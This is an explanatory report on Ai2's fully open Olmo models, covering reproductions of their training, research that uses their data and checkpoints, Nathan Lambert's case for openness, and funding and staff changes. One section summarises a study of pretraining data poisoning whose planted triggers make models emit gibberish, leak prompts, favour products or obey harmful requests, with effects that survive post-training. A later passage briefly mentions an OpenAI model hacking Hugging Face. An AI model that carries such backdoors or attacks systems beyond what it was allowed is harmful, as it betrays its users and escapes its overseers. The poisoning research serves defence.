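Google's training loss, the average prediction error, followed Ai2's published curve and ended at the same level. The engineers also compared the models on held-out text, which neither had trained on. This check was essential because MaxText at one point appeared to be doing better than Ai2's run, but the held-out tests showed no real improvement. A bug in the data loader, the program that feeds text to the model, had let the model memorise training text, which lowered its training loss without making it better at predicting new text.

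Google also reproduced mid-training, on an older generation of TPUs. It has written recipes for the long-context stage and for post-training but has not run them. So the reproduction covers the 7B base model before its final stage, but not the chat or reasoning models.

This is strong evidence that Ai2's code, settings and processed data are complete enough for another organisation to repeat the pretraining on different hardware. It is weaker evidence that an outsider could do so alone, because the post lists an "Ai2 Team" among its authors. Google also started from text that Ai2 had already filtered, mixed and tokenised, so the run did not test whether anyone could rebuild Dolma 3 from the raw web.

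The shared starting weights are a smaller concern, because they were untrained and Google also did a separate run from its own random weights. The loss in that run stayed close to Ai2's curve and slightly below it. However, the run lasted only about 50,000 steps, or 3.5% of the total, and the engineers checked only its training loss.

Others have tried to reproduce Olmo models with less help. Hall's *Olmo 7B Replication* describes an attempt by Stanford's Marin project to reproduce an earlier 7B model using Ai2's data and a nearly identical design. Post-training may be harder to reproduce. At least one outside team reran the supervised fine-tuning of Olmo 3 7B Instruct after adapting a script that depended on Ai2's internal software, and its model scored lower than Ai2's on ZebraLogic.

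### Tracing an answer to the training text

When Ai2 launched Olmo 3, Ai2 promised "full traceability back to training data". The main tool for this is OLMoTrace, which Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) describe in *OLMoTrace*. It searches an index of the training text, 4.6 trillion tokens for OLMo 2, and returns results within seconds:

1. It finds the longest stretches of the model's answer that appear word for word in the training text.
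2. It keeps those made up of the rarest words, since common phrases match almost everywhere.
3. It fetches up to ten training documents for each stretch.
4. It ranks the documents by how closely their wording resembles the whole conversation.

A match in OLMoTrace shows that the model could have learned a phrase from a document, but not that the document caused the answer. The model might have given the same answer without it, or drawn on pages that make the same point in other words. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, tried the tool with Olmo 3 and found the matching documents looked irrelevant to his question. OLMoTrace is more useful for narrower checks, such as whether the model copied a passage or where it might have learned a false date.

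### When more training makes a model worse

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used Ai2's intermediate checkpoints to test whether more pretraining makes a base model better after fine-tuning, as developers usually assume. They gave the same instruction training to copies of OLMo-1B from different points in its pretraining. The copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. The researchers' explanation is that long pretraining makes the weights more sensitive, so later changes do more damage to what the model has learned.

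They also pretrained smaller models to test the explanation, but the checkpoints let them observe the effect in a model Ai2 had trained for other purposes.

### Random rewards and the Qwen models

Ai2 released the RL-Zero models partly because meaningless rewards had appeared to work in reinforcement learning on Alibaba's Qwen models. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, had asked how much the reward mattered. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct rewards, with rewards for wrong answers, and with rewards assigned at random, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems:

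| Reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Wrong answers | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |

The meaningless rewards often failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2. The researchers concluded that training had mostly brought out something Qwen could already do. In particular, Qwen often works through problems by writing code that it never runs. It did so in 65% of its answers before training and in over 90% afterwards, even with the meaningless rewards.

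In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues suspected that Qwen had also seen the test. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, and it completed 54.6% of the questions word for word, while Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8%. On a newer set of problems, Qwen completed none. This is good evidence of contamination, but it is indirect, because nobody outside Alibaba can search the training data.

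The first study used OLMo 2 mainly as a comparison model, and the finished weights would have been enough for that. Open data matters more for the follow-up question of why the models differ. Lambert notes that Olmo 3 lets researchers study how the reasoning examples in mid-training affect the model's behavior during reinforcement learning. Several *Spurious Rewards* authors, including Rulin Shao, also worked on Olmo 3.

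### Poisoned training data

The study most clearly relevant to safety is *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* by Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024). Anyone can put text on the web, so an attacker could plant text in the hope that a developer will train on it. To test whether the effects of this text would survive post-training, the researchers trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch, using the OLMo design and about 100 billion tokens of Dolma with planted text mixed in. They then applied supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning.

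Researchers tested four attacks, which aimed to make the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared, reveal its prompt, favour one product or claim over another, or obey harmful requests. When planted text made up 0.1% of the data, the first three still had a measurable effect after post-training. The gibberish attack persisted even at 0.001%, or about 1 million tokens in 100 billion.

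The experiment required a realistic recipe and dataset that the researchers could alter before training. It also bears on Willison's question about whether Olmo 3's open data can protect against such backdoors. People who know or suspect a trigger phrase can search the published text for it. Finding an unknown one among trillions of tokens is much harder, and an attacker can also read the published filters.

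Ai2 says its open releases have helped independent researchers uncover unintended model behaviours (in work with Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally), gaps in medical knowledge, the origins of reasoning abilities and the reuse of human-written text, including text from books.

### Olmicro, a suite built for experiments

Most academic groups cannot afford to retrain a 7B model. Many have therefore relied on Pythia, but it dates from 2023. Its largest model does no better than chance on MMLU and can handle only 2,048 tokens at once. Ai2 designed Olmicro as a modern replacement.

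Ai2 trained all five sizes (275M, 450M, 810M, 1.4B and 2.7B) with the same three-stage recipe and published 1,707 intermediate checkpoints, most of them 1,000 steps apart. Pretraining the smallest model takes about a day on one machine with eight GPUs, so a university group could repeat the run several times, changing one thing each time. The largest takes about a week on 16 such machines, or over 100 times as much GPU time.

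On the test suite that Ai2 built for Olmo 3, Olmicro 2.7B averages 56.5. SmolLM3 3B, an open model from Hugging Face, averages 56.7 but was trained on more than twice as many tokens. More important for research, the models improve predictably with size. Ai2 fitted a trend line to the scores of the four smaller models, and it predicted the largest model's score to within 0.3 points. This is some reason to expect average results from small models to carry over to somewhat larger ones, though individual abilities may improve less predictably.

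The larger Olmicro models had more training text, from 423 billion pretraining tokens for the smallest to 5.07 trillion for the largest, which limits what researchers can conclude from comparing them. If the 2.7B model can do something that the 275M model can't, either its size or the extra text could be the reason. Pythia is better suited to isolating the effect of size, because all its models had the same amount of text.

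Eighty percent of Olmicro's layers are recurrent, so they carry a running summary of the text forward instead of looking back at every earlier token. Findings about Olmicro may therefore not hold for standard transformers such as Olmo 3. They may be more relevant to the next Olmo, which will also use recurrent layers.

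## Why does Nathan Lambert argue for full openness, and can a non-profit pay for it?

Nathan Lambert helped build Olmo and has long argued publicly that more developers should release models the way Ai2 does. He joined Ai2 in October 2023, led its post-training work and left in mid-2026. He also founded the ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models), a campaign for fully open models built in the United States. He now heads Trillium Labs, a non-profit that works on "the open science of frontier AI", according to Interconnects.

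Trillium Labs is young, and an early page for it on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, listed one team member and no models. The lab focuses on post-training. In *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models*, Lambert (2026) names six questions he thinks researchers neglect, including how to build open practice environments for reinforcement learning and how training shapes a model's personality.

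Lambert has a stake in the debate. Trillium presumably needs funders who share his views, and Arcee AI, an American developer of open models, has paid him as an adviser since June 2026. In his Harvard lecture, Lambert also gave a career reason: he was not an AI insider when he started, and open models set him apart.

### A recipe that others can change

In October 2024, in Interconnects' *Why I build open language models*, Lambert described his job as "white rice research". He said Ai2's models were solid but usually not quite as good as Meta's, and much of the work was documentation. He saw the models more as research infrastructure than as products. He made the same point when he left, in *Farewell Ai2*, also in Interconnects. He argued that Ai2 could never answer all the interesting questions about training by itself, so it should publish recipes that let others ask their own.

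But a lot of research needs only the weights. Lambert (2026) acknowledges in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that researchers in the United States and China worked on Llama when it was the best open model, and now work on Qwen. Someone testing a new fine-tuning method has good reason to pick the stronger model, even if its training data is secret.

In Interconnects' *Teaching Everyone to Fish for Tokens*, Nathan Lambert argues for full openness by analogy with software. He compares downloaded weights to one version of a program, and a full recipe to an operating system such as Linux, because any company can change the recipe and run it again to produce new weights. The analogy works well for research on training, such as the poisoning experiments that needed an editable dataset, but less well for cost. Anyone with a laptop can rebuild a piece of software, while a full Olmo 3 run costs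 millions of dollars.

### Regulators and the concentration of power

Lambert also argued in 2024 that open models would let regulators examine AI systems without relying on whatever access a company arranges. Ai2 similarly argues in *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) that trust should come from evidence that independent researchers can check.

However, a regulator who studies Olmo learns mainly about Olmo, and the most capable systems are closed. In his later writing, Lambert makes the more modest claim that open research supplies the language people use to understand AI and trains the next generation of researchers. That is plausible, but an official who understands how models are trained still can't check a company's claims about its closed model.

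Lambert's argument about power was at first largely about Meta, whose Llama dominated open models in 2024. He warned that Meta could stop releasing models at any time and that its licences were restrictive. He wanted the profits from AI to go to companies that build products instead of a few large platforms. A reader who had worked at Google and Meta replied that Llama's success should help truly open projects, since Meta did not compete with Ai2 for funding and a partly open model gave others something to study. Ai2's history supports the reader. Its team built Tülu 3, the 2024 project in which it coined the term RLVR, on Meta's base model and tried to beat Meta's post-training. Lambert's worry about licences has held up better. He notes that Meta's Muse Spark Open requires companies that sell access to the model to make a separate agreement once they pass a $20 million threshold.

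Open weights alone let a company run a model on its own machines without depending on the developer's prices or goodwill. If the developer stops, another group can use the published recipe to train a successor. But Lambert conceded in 2024 that few organisations have the resources to take part, so not everyone who can see the decisions has a say in them.

### An American answer to DeepSeek

On July 4, 2025, Lambert launched "The American DeepSeek Project", named after the Chinese lab. His goal was to build, within two years, a fully open American model that matched the scale and performance of the public frontier models of the time (Price, 2025, *Nathan Lambert's ATOM Project Seeks American Open Source AI Models*). Lambert said he wanted to build it at Ai2. The ATOM Project followed in August.

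By then, Chinese labs were leading in open models. Willison quotes Lambert's November 2025 estimate that many Chinese companies had needed only six months to roughly match the best open models. Lambert had also written in *Interconnects* that people vastly underestimate how many companies cannot use Qwen or DeepSeek. He is more concerned about AI research, and expects China to become its global home within a few years because ideas spread more freely among Chinese labs.

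An American open-weight model would be enough for companies that only want an alternative to Qwen. Amazon's Ergo, which is not known for full openness, is already well past the mid-2025 frontier, so it has met the performance half of Lambert's goal ahead of the July 2027 deadline. Full openness is also an awkward tool for national competition, because a public recipe is available to Chinese labs too. This doesn't weaken Lambert's argument about research, which depends on ideas circulating.

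In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Yoav Artzi (2026), a Cornell professor who also works at Google DeepMind, suspects that Chinese industrial policy, including subsidies, is behind the rise of the country's open-model labs. He says outsiders probably can't establish how much support the labs get, but if his suspicion is right, the Allen Institute, an American non-profit, is competing with labs backed by the Chinese state.

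### Weights that nobody can recall

Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot take it back or make them install a safer version. In his 2024 essay, Lambert wrote that many of the risks experts had expected from open models, including disinformation, phishing and biosecurity risks, "have been disproven". He made an exception for image generators, which he thought probably needed narrow regulation.

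A reader who had used OLMo checkpoints in research objected that the paper Lambert cited showed less than he claimed, only that existing studies were not sufficient to prove that the risks exist. The reader was right to make this distinction, because good open language models had been available for only about a year and people were still finding new ways to adapt them. A model that was harmless in one test might be effective for phone scams with the right fine-tuning and a synthetic voice.

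The same reader offered a better defence of OLMo, arguing that it gave bad actors very little extra because Llama's weights were already public, while its data and code gave researchers a great deal. This argument still holds because much stronger open-weight models are available today, but it would be weaker for the kind of model the ATOM Project wants. If a fully open model led the field, releasing it would increase the capability available for misuse.

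Artzi accepts that closed models can be misused too, but he compares releasing a model openly to leaving a pistol on the table, and keeping it closed to locking the pistol in a cabinet. He adds that governments can more easily regulate a few large companies, and that victims have someone to hold liable. His example is the 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, which then turned to OpenAI. The incident also counts against his argument, since keeping the weights private did not prevent the attack.

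According to Mozilla, US policymakers debated banning open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. That July, Ai2 warned that the next phase of US policy would affect whether universities and non-profits could keep taking part in advanced AI development.

### From catching up to living with the gap

In his November 2025 launch post for Olmo 3 on Interconnects, Lambert wrote that fully open models had to perform competitively to remain viable, and that copies of models from six to twelve months earlier would not be enough.

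Three months later, he wrote that by far the most likely outcome was for the best open models to stay six to nine months behind the best closed ones. Open developers had kept up partly by distilling closed models, but he thought distillation would help less as reinforcement learning grew, because a model trained that way learns more from its own attempts than from a teacher model. He also called some of his earlier excitement misguided. He had been using open models to follow the frontier, but now expected their main influence to come more slowly, through basic research and the spread of AI outside the richest countries.

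By the time Lambert left Ai2, he thought fully open post-training recipes were about as far behind as they had ever been, and falling further behind. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026), he blames the resources required and compares the situation to pretraining at the start of 2023. He thinks the problem can be solved with enough money and commitment.

So his case now depends less on Olmo keeping pace and more on its being useful while it lags. That argument is easier to defend, given what researchers have done with the models, but it is harder to convince investors with it. Lambert thinks the most likely future is one where open models fill many small, specialised uses, such as company agents that work on private data, while closed models keep the most valuable markets.

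### What a model costs

Artzi points out that open-source software depends largely on people donating their time. Training a model also takes hardware and energy, which somebody has to pay for. He adds that if open models learn from the outputs of closed ones, they also depend on the closed companies' spending. Olmo 3 is a mild case, since some of its training text came from Google's and OpenAI's models.

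For a model of Olmo's size, the final run is fairly cheap. Ettinger and colleagues put it at about 56 days on 1,024 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs, at an estimated cost of $2.75 million. That implies a price of $2 per GPU-hour:

56 days × 24 hours × 1,024 GPUs × $2 ≈ $2.75 million

Experiments add much more to the cost. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) estimates that exploratory work is in some cases 82% of a training effort. If that share applied to Olmo 3, the final run would be the other 18% of a computing bill of about $15 million, before salaries. Ai2 uses the figure to argue for openness, because other labs can skip experiments whose results Ai2 has published.

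Arcee's spending is in the same range. In Interconnects' *Arcee AI goes all in on open models*, Lambert quotes the company's total as $20 million for four models in six months, including salaries and data. A well-funded non-profit can afford sums like these, but not what the largest companies spend. Nvidia is reportedly spending $26 billion on its open-model effort.

### Ai2 loses its chief executive and much of the Olmo team

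On March 12, 2026, Ai2 announced that its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, was leaving after more than two and a half years. Bill Hilf, who chairs the board, told GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to do research at the largest scale, where companies spend billions of dollars a year on computing. Hilf said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit", and that the board had to consider whether trying to keep up was the best use of charitable money. He added that work on Olmo would continue and that all of Ai2's programmes for 2026 were fully funded.

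Later that month, Microsoft hired Farhadi, chief operating officer Sophie Lebrecht and two research leaders, Ranjay Krishna and Hanna Hajishirzi, who had co-led the Olmo project. By May, at least ten former Ai2 staff had joined Microsoft's Superintelligence team, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft adds more former Ai2 researchers to its Superintelligence team*. They included Luca Soldaini, Kyle Lo and Dirk Groeneveld, the lead author of the first OLMo paper. Lambert left Ai2 soon afterwards.

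Ai2 called this "a small number of departures". Ten people is about 5% of a staff of roughly 200, but GeekWire says the group included the core of the Olmo effort. Lambert wrote in 2024 that a handful of people drove most of the progress on OLMo, so the loss is probably much larger than the headcount suggests.

Money was part of the reason. Paul Allen's company and then his estate used to fund Ai2. Its main funder today is a foundation with $3.1 billion, the Fund for Science and Technology, which exists because Allen left instructions to create it. In GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers*, people familiar with the situation said the fund was replacing Ai2's overall annual budget with grants for specific proposals. They expected it to favour practical uses of AI over open foundation models. The fund replied that Ai2's work and mission had not changed and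 that it was still developing its own strategies. The claim that the fund's preferences are shifting comes from unnamed sources, but it fits with what Hilf said on the record.

Bishop (2026), in *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*, reports that Google is giving the institute about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, to turn a weather model into an open tool for climate projections. Ai2 plans to release the training code. The grant supports open work, but it is project funding and does not pay for Olmo.

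### The case that Olmo will continue

Ai2's best evidence of stable funding is a five-year, $152 million project called Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science, or OMAI. Nvidia is contributing $77 million and the US National Science Foundation the rest. The total averages about $30 million a year, roughly twice the estimate above for Olmo 3's computing. The money also has to cover multimodal and scientific models, but it should be enough to keep building language models of about the current size. A new computing cluster for the project came online in spring 2026.

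Ai2 has also begun to rebuild the team. Iz Beltagy, another leading author of the first OLMo paper, has returned as research lead. Noah Smith, who heads OMAI, stayed. Peter Clark, a founding member of the institute, became interim chief executive, and in May the board was still looking for a permanent one.

Ai2 is preparing for a next generation of larger models. In October 2026 it released Olmo-core 3, training software that Wiggers says it designed for mixture-of-experts models with up to around a trillion parameters. The computation such models need grows more slowly than their total size. The release does not show that Ai2 can afford to train a model that large.

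Ai2 is also still publishing post-training work. *Introducing DR Tulu 2* describes a 4-billion-parameter research agent that Ai2 released with its code and data on December 1, 2026. Ai2 trained the agent entirely in simulated search environments, a small step towards the open reinforcement learning environments that Lambert says are missing.

### Who else publishes data and code

A Swiss public consortium trained Apertus on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. Taxpayers paid for it, so its future depends more on public budgets than on sales.

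Marin, the Stanford project, also publishes all three, and Lambert lists it alongside Olmo as open source. Google has provided much of Marin's computing through a programme that gives researchers free use of its TPU chips. Like Ai2, Marin relies on a company that sells closed models.

Nvidia has far more money than either project, but its Nemotron models are not fully open. Nvidia releases the training code and, in Lambert's words, "all the data they legally can", so some of the data remains unpublished.

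Nvidia's motive is commercial, since the more companies train and run their own models, the more chips it can sell. Artzi adds that these customers would be too small to design their own chips. Lambert expects open-source AI to depend increasingly on Nvidia's money, and thinks the investment has to start paying off within a few years. Ai2 shares this risk because Nvidia is paying for half of OMAI.
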